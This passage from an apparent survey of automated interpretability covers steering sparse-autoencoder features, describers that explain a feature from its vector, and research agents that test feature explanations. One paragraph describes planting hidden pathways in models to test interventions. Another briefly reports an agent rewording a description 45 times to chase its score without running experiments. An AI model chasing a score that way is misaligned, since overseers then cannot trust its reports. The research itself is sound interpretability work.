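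Automated judges don't always detect when steering has gone too far. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that persona traits became more visible under moderate steering and less visible under stronger steering, while coherence fell steadily. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), by contrast, a judge's score for the target concept kept rising as the text became less coherent. Doubling the steering strength on Pythia-2.8B raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. The results may differ because a few repeated words can be enough to recognise a concept, while a persona only shows in coherent sentences. Both studies used steering vectors built for chosen concepts or traits, but a describer reading the output of an SAE feature could also fail to detect excessive steering.

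Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong enough intervention is trivially easy to describe, because the model produces much the same output whatever the prompt. They recommend comparing features at equal strength, and measure strength by its effect on the output. For each prompt they take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the ordinary next-token probabilities *p* and the steered ones *p*′, then average over prompts:

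strength = average of Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*) / *p*′(*t*)]

The sum runs over every token *t* and is zero if steering changes nothing. The last column of the toy table gives its value for that one prompt. Comparing features at equal divergence is fairer than comparing them at equal activation, because the same activation can change the output a lot for one feature and barely at all for another.

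Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this measure to generate text for their output test. For each of two target divergences, 0.25 and 0.5, they searched for one positive and one negative clamping value. In the toy example, strengths below 1 reach both targets. They also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features. The test results were similar, but more of the text degenerated. For example, a feature for buying and downloading products made the model write "purchase" over and over.

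*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* instead measures strength inside the model, by dividing the length of the change to the vector by the vector's original length. This is simple to compute, but two changes of equal length can have very different effects on the text.

### One feature at several strengths

Researchers usually check a label by steering the feature at one typical strength and seeing whether the text fits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this examines only one cell of a much larger grid. One axis is the steering coefficient *c*, and the other is what researchers steer: the feature alone, several features together, or a random direction that distorts the residual stream by the same amount.

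Their main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They looked for features that were much more active when the model answered introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, than when it wrote recipes or explained how to change a tyre. They labelled one of these features "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most tended to open with a denial of having thoughts or emotions. They then steered this feature while the model answered eight questions about its identity, sampling 12 answers per question at each steering coefficient.

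| Coefficient | Texts with a disclaimer | Texts without heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0% |

When the feature was amplified at +500, the model mostly switched to a contemplative voice, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective vocabulary rose from 0.62 to 15.2 words per hundred. A feature that only produced disclaimers should instead have produced at least as many when amplified.

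The new voice was fully coherent in only a minority of texts. Most later repeated the same phrases, and vocabulary diversity (the share of words in a text that are distinct) was 46% of its normal level. A standard check for repeated words and characters flagged no texts as degenerate, because they repeated whole phrases.

A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner results. At −200, the share of texts using a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the texts were almost as diverse as normal. The share with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Most of the texts therefore had both, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the change as one voice replacing the other.

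Their relabelling experiment suggests the original Qwen label was also part of the problem. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.7 described the feature from four of its top texts without being told their source. Both descriptions were about introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Someone starting from either description would be much less surprised by a contemplative voice.

Two further runs used texts written under steering at +500, and both produced the description "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The words "applied indiscriminately to any topic" are new, and useful for predicting the effect of steering. But the prompts may account for some of the difference, because the steered texts included recipes and tyre instructions, while the top texts all answered introspective questions.

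One feature, labelled as being about humans and art, produced more philosophical vocabulary as its coefficient rose from −1000 to +500, with little loss of coherence. Another seemed to lose its effect at +1000, but 88.9% of the texts generated at that coefficient were word loops or nonsense.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features to find out how common voice switches are, using a rule they had fixed in advance. A feature counted as a voice switch if, at some strength, words typical of its top texts became much rarer while the output stayed free of obvious loops and the unsteered model did not assign it too low a probability. In 12,000 texts, one feature met the rule, but it was a false alarm because its output consisted of single words separated by commas.

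The rule couldn't have caught the disclaimer feature either. Its typical words became more common under steering, and text in the new voice scored 6.8 times as high on surprise, measured with the unsteered model, as that model's usual output. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so the surprise limit favoured degenerate text over a real change of voice.

In a second search, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked steered texts by how far the vocabulary had shifted and asked language models to examine the top ten. The models judged all ten degenerate. The disclaimer feature's switch ranked second, so they presumably judged it degenerate too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that Qwen starts to repeat itself at the strengths needed to change its voice, and they don't estimate how common switches are. For now, the main evidence for coherent switches is the Gemma feature.

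### Three features at once

The second part of the study steered the disclaimer feature together with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The three vectors point in almost unrelated directions. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and tyre instructions intact. Suppressing all three at −500 preserved the format of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as a tomato soup whose main ingredient was "Tomato Vc. 100+". An explanation of a car engine got stuck repeating "high-pressure".

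The three pushes together are 1.91 times as large as a single push, so the damage could come from size alone. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the joint condition with a single feature and with random directions at −1000. All three conditions made the residual stream about 1.5 times as long and turned it by the same angle. The researchers also tried five sets of three unrelated features, each with the same combined push as the original three. They used a strict detector to count texts containing the placeholder codes and checked separately for obvious loops.

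| What they suppressed | Texts with placeholders | Obvious loops |
|---|---|---|
| The three features, at −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% |
| The philosophy feature alone, at −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions, at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% |
| Five unrelated sets of three, at −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% |

The 95% confidence interval for the three features, 4.8% to 18.7%, is well above that for random directions, 0.11% to 0.54%. The gap widens when the flagged texts are read, because all seven joint cases were real but three of the six random ones were ordinary phrases in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". This is good evidence that the kind of damage depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. However, random directions caused obvious loops about twice as often as the three features did.

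There is weaker evidence that steering three features together has an effect that pushing one feature harder can't produce. On Qwen, the confidence intervals for the three-feature and one-feature conditions overlap slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features caused loops in 20.8% of the recipes and instructions, compared with 12.5% for one feature pushed equally hard and none for random directions. The difference between three features and one could easily be chance. On Gemma, the loops appeared under amplification instead, in 58.3% of these texts with three features and 1.7% with random directions.

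Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the three features "jointly necessary" for filling a text with sensible content. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they subtracted a fixed amount instead of removing the features. They had selected the features for being much more active on introspective questions than on recipes, so clamping all three to zero would probably change a recipe very little. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on introspective answers than on recipes and instructions. If its vector has a length near 1, a push of 500 is about forty times that difference. The recipes broke down in a state that the model may never reach by itself.

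### Effects outside the ordinary range

A single steering run can show how adding a feature's vector at one strength changed the output on the prompts tested. A comparison with random vectors of the same size can show that the change depends on the vector's direction and not only on its size. Neither result shows whether the feature has the same effect at its usual activations.

Suppose a later neuron in the toy model activates only when the first entry of the residual stream exceeds 20, and then promotes "butter". If the war feature's activation never goes above 3 in ordinary text, it contributes at most 12 to that entry, and the neuron may never activate. Clamping the feature to 6 raises its contribution to 24, which is enough to activate the neuron. The steered text would then mention butter, and a describer could accurately summarise an effect that the feature never has in ordinary text.

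Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such cases "pernicious" and give constructed examples. They note that some published experiments multiply features by up to 15. Ordinary values can also combine into an unnatural state. If a model's natural vectors are those within a circle of radius *r* around the origin, then (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both natural, but taking one entry from each gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle. Similarly, an ordinary level of "war" could be unnatural in the middle of a soup recipe. Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions produce unnatural states, though many of these may be harmless because later layers ignore the difference.

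*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) plants hidden pathways in pretrained language models to test whether interventions can produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behave normally, but an intervention can activate them. When researchers used an optimiser to search for interventions that produced the expected answer on one task, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways. An SAE feature's direction is learned by reconstructing activations, so it is less likely to act through such pathways than a direction chosen for its effect on the answer.

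The same work describes a way to detect the problem. After an intervention, researchers keep activity in later parts of the model within the range seen in natural runs that give the same output, and measure how much of the effect disappears. This check separated genuine successes from false ones well when the hidden pathway caused unusual activity in individual units. It could also show whether a described steering effect depends on parts of the model behaving abnormally.

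A simpler precaution is to steer more gently. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* changes a feature by only a quarter of its standard deviation in each direction and compares the two outputs. The effect of such a small change can be measured in the logits but would often be invisible in a short text. In a single study, Danilov and colleagues used a quarter or half of a typical peak activation when they wanted to stay within the features' natural range, but twice the peak when Qwen had to read the text and describe the effect.

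## Language models that describe a component from its vector alone

After a steered model writes text, a second model has to infer from the text what changed. Researchers can avoid using a second model by prompting the steered model to explain the vector. They give it a prompt such as *The meaning of the word "X" is* and replace the model's own vector at the position of "X" with the component's vector. The model's continuation is the description. If "X" were the word "war", the model would write a dictionary definition of war. A component's vector that promotes "war" might be similar enough to the model's own vector for the word to produce much the same definition.

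The description depends only on the prompt and on how the model's later layers process one vector. The describer gets no excerpts, token lists or steered texts.

### Self-description without training

The idea dates from early 2024. *SelfIE* (2024) had a language model describe its own activation states in this way, without further training. *Patchscopes* (2024) set out a general framework in which researchers choose the model, prompt, position and layer to take a vector from, and separately choose where to insert it. The logit lens is a special case of this framework.

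A component's vector is fixed, so it needs no source prompt. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, multiplied a feature's decoder vector by a chosen scale and inserted it at layer 2 of Gemma 2B. When the scale was too low, the model gave contradictory definitions, and when the scale was too high, it gave empty ones, for example that "X" is a term for some particular thing.

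Steering too strongly often produces visibly broken text, but a wrong definition can be as fluent as a correct one. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature in Llama-3.3-70B that activates on code defining event handlers, which are functions that run when something happens in a program. At scale 1, the untrained method described the feature as "a small hill or mound of earth". At scale 2, it described a device that detects and reports an event, and at scale 3, a formal meeting. Only the scale 2 description is close to correct.

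Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to choose the scale automatically with two measures. The first is the cosine similarity between the feature's vector and the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, ten or so layers further on. It indicates whether the feature's information has reached the place where the answer begins, but it keeps rising after the definitions have become generic. The second is the entropy of the first word of the answer, which grows as the model loses track of the meaning. They combined the two:

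score = *α* × similarity − (1 − *α*) × entropy

Llama 70B classified the descriptions at the three best scales as matching the label in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, for about 54% of the features tested. The researchers also read 100 cases that Llama 70B had classified as not matching. When they accepted descriptions that gave the general meaning, only the self-description was right in 33 cases and only the Neuronpedia label in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. This is a respectable result for a 2-billion-parameter model describing its own features, but the Neuronpedia labels were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 had written them from a few excerpts.

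The method works badly for features about spelling. One feature activates on words that start with "Char", and the model defined it as "a give or gift", presumably because of the word "charity". Asking the model to repeat "X" four times instead of defining it sometimes recovered the letters.

The wording of the prompt also affects the description. A reader who commented on *Self-explaining SAE features* replaced "word" in the prompt with "concept" or "number" and got slightly different definitions at higher scales. At high scales, the definitions drifted towards letters of the alphabet, because the model was partly describing the placeholder "X". The reader got more consistent results with a shorter prompt and a special token for unreadable text.

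### Training a small adapter

Pepper and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained only a small transformation of the vector *h* before it enters the prompt:

*f*(*h*) = *αh* + *b*

Here *α* is a single number and *b* is a vector that is the same for every feature. For Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers. The training data were feature vectors paired with existing labels.

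The error in predicting held-out labels fell from 4.83 to 1.79, and to 1.62 with a somewhat larger adapter. About 85% of the total improvement came from *b*, which carries no information about any particular feature. The adapter therefore learned mostly what a typical label looks like. When the researchers gave the model a zero vector, it still wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. A trained describer may do the same for any vector it cannot interpret well.

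The vector still makes a large difference to accuracy. Pepper and colleagues had a model write texts from each description and checked whether the feature activated on them. On Llama-3.3-70B, 69.7% of the texts written from the adapter's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 50.0% for the labels the adapter was trained on and 48.1% for the untrained method. The adapter had an advantage because a first round of the same test picked the best of its six candidate descriptions. In a fairer comparison, where each label had five paraphrases to pick from, the labels scored 60.4%.

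A describer can produce more accurate descriptions than the labels it was trained on, because it learns from thousands of labels and their individual errors partly cancel out. For example, the event-handler feature shared its label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", with 50 other features, and 2% of the texts written from that label activated the feature. The adapter described the feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and 100% of the texts written from that description activated it. Pepper and colleagues say they chose this example for its contrast.

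### Activation Oracles

Other researchers fine-tune the model that writes the descriptions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning beats untrained methods at describing features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a model to answer any question about its vectors. The prompt specifies a layer, includes one placeholder per vector, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

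Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the ones that had produced the vectors. The main tests used activation states. In one, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model gives hints about but never states. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They warn that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when unsure because they weren't trained to express doubt.

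The results for components were less encouraging. The team labelled SAE features with GPT-5 mini, kept about 45,000 labels that passed a detection test, and turned them into 180,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature is related to stadiums. The labels cost roughly $1,000. Training on these questions made the oracle much better at describing features from their vectors, but it did not outperform GPT-5 mini working from excerpts. The training also barely improved the oracle's results on the other tests, so the team left the questions out of the final version.

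Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, set out to reduce two faults, invented details and vague answers. They made four changes:

- They wrote new training questions about what a model goes on to reason, which are hard to answer from the text so far.
- They used text that the target model had written itself.
- They supplied vectors from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
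- They doubled the strength of the injection.

They also released AObench, a suite of eleven tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the four changes raised the average from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Doubling the injection strength barely changed the average but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, but many answers were still vague.

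One AObench test that is particularly relevant to faithfulness checks whether the oracle's answers differ as they should when it is given vectors from identical words that followed different earlier text. A describer that ignored the vectors, or read only the words they came from, would fail. However, all eleven tests use activation states, so a good score doesn't show that an oracle can describe a neuron or a feature.

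Bauer and colleagues also found an easy way to filter out guesses. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. The same method would work on a feature's vector, except that it would not filter out a default answer, because the model would give that answer every time.

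### Learning from a catalogue

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a describer only for SAE features. They insert a feature's vector at the layer it belongs to, freeze everything up to that layer, and fine-tune the later layers to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. A language model first filters out labels that are vague or that the excerpts don't support.

A judge decided whether the describer's descriptions of features it hadn't seen agreed with their labels. Without training, Gemma 3 27B's descriptions agreed with 1.6% of the labels in the main test set. Training on 1,500 labels raised this to 36.4%, and training on 48,000 raised it to 52.3%. Training also removed most of the sensitivity to injection strength. Agreement stayed between 50.6% and 53.6% over a tenfold range of strengths, and fell to 18.9% only when the injection was very weak.

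Model size and depth both mattered. With 12,000 training labels, agreement was as follows:

| Model | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% (layer 7) | 3.9% (layer 22) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% (layer 9) | 11.2% (layer 29) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% (layer 16) | 24.5% (layer 53) |

The drop in later layers may occur because a vector that enters late has few layers left to turn it into a sentence. But each layer has its own SAE, and the features of later SAEs may be harder to describe. Vocabulary projection is least reliable in early layers, so the two methods could complement each other.

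A description can differ from a feature's label and still be more accurate. The catalogue describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained describer wrote "forever", and the feature's strongest activations are always on that word. The describer also receives the vector a feature writes but learns to predict what an activation-based method would have said about the feature. For the business feature that promotes "war", "competition between companies" would therefore count as a success and "war" as a failure, although "war" better describes what the vector does.

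The describer seems to respond to the content of a vector instead of looking up memorised labels. When Meng and colleagues injected a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, it wrote "love of coffee". They chose such examples by hand, so a test on a second SAE for the same layer is better evidence. Without further training, the describer's descriptions agreed with 64.4% of that SAE's labels.

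### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, also begin with catalogue labels, but then correct the describer with measurements from the target model. They inject the feature's vector *v* after the second layer, by the same formula as Activation Oracles:

*h*′ = *h* + (‖*h*‖ / ‖*v*‖) *v*

Here *h* is the describer's own vector at the placeholder. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it, so there is no need to search for a scale. The toy "war" vector, (4, 0, −1), has a length of about 4.1. If *h* has a length of 10, the formula adds (9.7, 0, −2.4), and it would add the same vector if the toy vector were ten times longer. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to *h* instead of replacing *h* with it because replacement had made the numbers at the placeholder grow as much as 100,000-fold during training.

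After the first stage of training, the describer writes six candidate descriptions for each feature. Another model writes four texts from each candidate, and the target model reads them. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation across its four texts.

Suppose the six candidates score 40, 37, 30, 12, 3 and 0. The candidate with 40 is the winner. The loser must score at least 15% lower, so 34 or less, and He and colleagues choose the highest-scoring candidate that qualifies, which here is the one with 30. The pair is difficult because the loser is also plausible. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then makes the describer more likely to produce the winner and less likely to produce the loser. A second round repeats the process with candidates from the improved describer.

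The descriptions become more specific as a result. For one Llama feature, the first stage produced "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of ten test sentences written from that description activated the feature strongly. After two rounds, the description mentioned the commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and all ten test sentences activated the feature strongly.

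He et al. compared SAEExplainer with the standard catalogue labels on 300 unseen features per layer. The activation score below is the share of new sentences, written from the description, that raise the feature's activation above half its recorded maximum. The output score is how often a judge, shown three sets of steered texts, picks the set that came from the described feature. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

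| Target model and layer | Activation score: labels | SAEExplainer | Output score: labels | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 46.1% | 62.7% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 54.5% | 57.3% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 58.4% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 52.3% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 53.6% | 64.0% | 67.7% |
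| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 26.6% | 33.0% | 38.3% |

The gains in the activation score are large but unsurprising, since training rewards nearly the same quantity. The output score is more interesting because it played no part in training. It rose in every layer, though by less than the activation score. On layer 15 of Llama, it was 6.7 points higher than for the standard labels (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.7). It was 6.0 points higher than for labels by GPT-5, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

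In layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, the describer's score of 38.3% is hard to distinguish from guessing, because the margin of error with 300 features is about 5.5 points. GPT-5's labels reached only 40.0% there, so the problem probably lies in the layer's features, or in how they respond to steering, rather than in this particular describer.

### Why an activation reward should help with outputs

The reward only measures whether a description leads to texts that activate the feature. It doesn't measure the feature's effect on the model's output, so training on it can improve the output score only indirectly.

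The improvement probably comes from more specific descriptions. The catalogue describes one Gemma feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", while SAEExplainer names the programming language Dart and parts of its core library. If steering produces text about Dart, a judge could recognise it from either description, but the vague one would also fit a control set containing other code. The reward penalises vague descriptions because texts written from them tend to miss the feature. He et al. also found that, for pairs of features with very different vectors, the catalogue's descriptions were suspiciously alike in 15.9% of cases, compared with 3.7% for SAEExplainer's.

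A second reason is that many features promote words similar to the ones that activate them, so a description that fits their inputs better also fits their outputs better. For the business feature, the reward would lower the output score, because "competition between companies" would get a higher reward than "war".

The experiments show signs of this conflict. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, the activation score kept rising and the output score kept falling. They suggest that choosing the highest-activating candidate from a larger pool can favor a narrow description that misses the feature's broader meaning. In Gemma-2-9B, descriptions of features close to the output still predicted activating inputs well, with over 80% passing a second activation test, but the output score was lowest for these features.

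The obvious remedy is to reward both. Researchers could steer each feature once and have a judge match the resulting texts against all six candidates. This would add one set of steering runs per feature instead of six.

### Steering an image model that sees nothing

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* applies the same idea to vision. A vision-language model has an encoder that turns an image into vectors and a language model that reads them. The researchers trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. They then gave the model a blank white image, added one feature's vector at every position in the encoder, and asked for a one-sentence description of the "highlighted element".

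In this setup, the vector enters the encoder at the layer it came from, and the language model describes the encoder's output as it normally would. This avoids a weakness of the text prompts, in which a vector from deep inside the model replaces a word. Such a vector is an unusual input unless the model has been trained to handle it.

The standard alternative is to show the model the five images that activate a feature most, with the active regions highlighted. For the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, the results were as follows:

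| Evidence given to the describer | Overlap with active regions | Ranking score | Activation on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image plus feature | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| Top five images | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 |
| Top five images plus feature | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 |

The ranking score is the probability that an image generated from the description activates the feature more than a randomly chosen photograph does. Using the blank image scores clearly lower than using real examples, but adding the feature's vector to the examples scores higher than either. All three columns measure what activates the feature, so they may undervalue a description based on the feature's effect.

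Random vectors of the same length served as a control. On a sample of 1,000 features, the ranking score was 0.691 for real features and 0.439 for random vectors, slightly worse than guessing. The descriptions therefore depend on the feature. They also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

The blank image helps most when a feature's top images are misleading. One feature's top images all showed birds in trees, and the describer wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With the blank image, it described what the feature responds to, a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. The researchers chose 300 features with especially large differences in overlap between the two methods. For InternVL3, the top images led to a description of an animal in 125 cases where the blank image led to a description of the background. Because of how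 the features were chosen, the error must be less common overall.

### No search, but nothing to check

These methods are faster because they don't scan a large body of text or images for examples, and each description takes one short generation. For Gemma 3, the blank-image method processes one image per feature, while the standard method processes five after scanning the whole image collection. These methods can also describe features that never activate on the available data.

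Trained describers save less of this work than they seem to, because their training labels came from such a scan. For Gemma-2-9B, He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer on 15,000 of an SAE's 16,384 features, which left fewer than 1,400 to describe. The training is worthwhile if the describer also works on other SAEs, as SAEVerbalizer did.

A description generated from a vector alone gives readers no evidence to check it against. They can check a label based on vocabulary projection against the token list, and an activation-based label against the excerpts. The describer would also have written a description whatever the vector was. Gemma 3 27B, the model that describes real features best, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight" when given the blank image with no feature added. The two smaller versions correctly reported a white space.

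A few simple checks can partly make up for this. Running the describer with no vector and with random vectors shows its default answers, and a description that resembles them is suspect. Using a second method with different weaknesses also helps. In the vision experiments, descriptions based on top images scored higher the more closely they resembled the blank-image description of the same feature. Neither check establishes whether a description carries privileged information from the target model, which needs separate tests. Natural language autoencoders are an attempt at a stricter check on activation states, in which a second model must rebuild the vector from the text.

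## Research agents that run experiments and report a component's function

A one-pass describer works only from the evidence that a fixed pipeline collects. If the excerpts for the business feature all come from articles about takeovers, the describer can't test whether a sentence about rival football clubs would activate it too. An agent is a language model that can run such checks itself. It proposes several explanations for a component, writes inputs or chooses interventions that should distinguish between them, reads the results and revises the explanations, often over many rounds.

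An early example is MAIA, a system for vision models that Rott Shaham and colleagues published in 2024. In MAIA, a vision-language model designs its own experiments, using tools that synthesise images and find real ones that activate a neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a rerun with GPT-4o that cost about $65 per 100 neurons for one image model and $116 for another. The first attempt produced no description for roughly 10 neurons of one model and 20 of the other.

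### Agents for SAE features

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent that explains the features of language models. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. It then writes a test sentence for each explanation, measures the feature's activation on it, and accepts, rejects or refines the explanation. For one feature in Qwen3-4B, the one-pass description identified it as English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", which didn't activate the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

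Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-pass descriptions in 12 layers of three models, using ten features per layer. The share of new sentences that strongly activated the described feature rose in every layer, from 12% to 67% in the best case. A simulator's predictions improved much less, and in one layer not at all. The larger gain on the sentence test is unsurprising, because SAGE runs nearly the same test while revising its descriptions.

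SAGE measures only activations. DAFI, the agent that Liu and colleagues built to write functional interpretations, also intervenes on the feature. It chooses the prompt, position and strength of the intervention, and lists the tokens whose logits change. Because it intervenes in contexts that activate the feature, it could detect context-dependent effects that TokenChange tends to average away.

Choosing the context also helps find the inputs that activate a feature. For one feature in Gemma-2 2B, DAFI ran the model on each of about 256,000 vocabulary tokens alone, and none activated the feature. It then put "Despite" in front of every token, and 39 of them activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "manageable".

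DAFI's output score is the share of the total logit increase that falls on words fitting the description, minus a penalty for suppressed words that the description wrongly covers. On 100 features, DAFI scored 66.7% and TokenChange 27.8%. The comparison favors DAFI because the agent sees its score after each round, has up to ten rounds, and keeps the best-scoring description. It can also respond to a low score by collecting new logit changes under a different prompt. On a set of 250 features, DAFI's first drafts averaged only 32.5%, so most of its advantage seems to come from revising against the score. A description that fits one set of logit changes may not predict the feature's effect in new text. DAFI also used about 758,000 tokens per feature, compared with fewer than 5,000 for TokenChange.

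An agent may ignore output evidence if using it doesn't raise the agent's score. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent tools for steering features and viewing the tokens they promote, partly because about 15% of the features they examined were easier to explain by their effects. But they scored the agent's descriptions only on activation tests, so it rarely steered. In one run, it reworded a description 45 times, trying to get a 2% improvement, without running another experiment.

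Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent averaged 81.6% on 27 features, slightly below the 83.8% of EleutherAI's one-pass pipeline. Human interpretability researchers with similar tools averaged 67.6%. One researcher described a feature as anticipating words related to applications, which scored 55% on detection, while the pipeline's description of the feature's input patterns scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human descriptions better by their own criteria, such as covering edge cases and effects, so the scores are weak evidence about which method works best.

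### From a concept to a feature

Agents can also start from a concept and search for a feature that represents it, as in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026). *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks this search. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or clinical symptoms, and has to find the best match among the 131,072 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT. It writes its own texts, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. Each of the 20 tasks has a reference feature that human experts chose or checked.

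Three scores measure the submitted feature. The first compares its average rank *r* among all features on texts about the concept with the expert feature's rank *r*ₑ:

rank score = 100 × 2*r*ₑ / (*r* + *r*ₑ)

A score of 100 means that the feature ranks as high as the expert's. The activation score measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from controls, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation. For the steering score, a judge rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the model's answers:

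steering score = 100 × max(0, [*T* − max(*T*₀, *T*ᵣ)] / 4)

Here *T* is the average rating under steering, *T*₀ the rating without it, and *T*ᵣ the rating with a random direction of the same size.

| Chosen by | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
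| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents came close to the experts on activation, but the highest steering score was little more than half the experts', and five of the ten agents scored less than half. The steering gap shows that a feature chosen for its activations often has little effect on the output. It doesn't show that the agents are bad at interpreting steering experiments, because they could measure only activations during the search. The experts also had the advantage of having checked their features on the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw.

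The overall score can undervalue a feature that is useful for steering. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.8 on steering, above the expert feature's 85. But the chosen feature's activations were weak, with an average rank of 643 against the expert feature's 13, so its rank score was only 4.

Some agents designed good experiments but misread the results. When searching for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 tested "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that a promising candidate responded to the letters "cat", and correctly rejected it. But in one search for Portuguese, it submitted a feature that had activated more on its English control text (4.50) than on the Portuguese text (3.81). GLM-5.2 tested a medical history without symptoms, dismissed the activation of 70.25 as negligible, and submitted a feature that responds to the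 format of clinical documents.

### Explaining the parts of a circuit

A circuit is a set of components that work together on a task. The best-known example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and Wang and colleagues published an analysis of its circuit in 2022. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses six published circuit analyses to test whether an agent can reproduce human explanations. Two are on indirect objects, and the other four cover comparing years, forming acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which box contains an object. The largest circuit has 64 attention heads.

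Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, was given the components of each circuit and had to explain what each one did. It could view a head's attention pattern, which shows how much weight the head gives each earlier token, and apply the logit lens to the head's output. Its third main tool was activation patching, which runs the model on two prompts and copies a component's output from one run into the other.

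Suppose that in a second prompt Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The agent takes what a head writes at the final "to" in this prompt and substitutes it at the same position in the original prompt. The effect is

effect = *p*′(Mary) − *p*(Mary)

where *p*′ is the probability after the substitution. If the effect is negative, the head was helping the model reach the right answer, and if it is positive, the head was holding that answer back. No effect could mean that the head doesn't matter, or that its two outputs carry the same relevant information. Unlike strong steering, patching inserts a vector that the model did produce, although the vector may not fit its new context.

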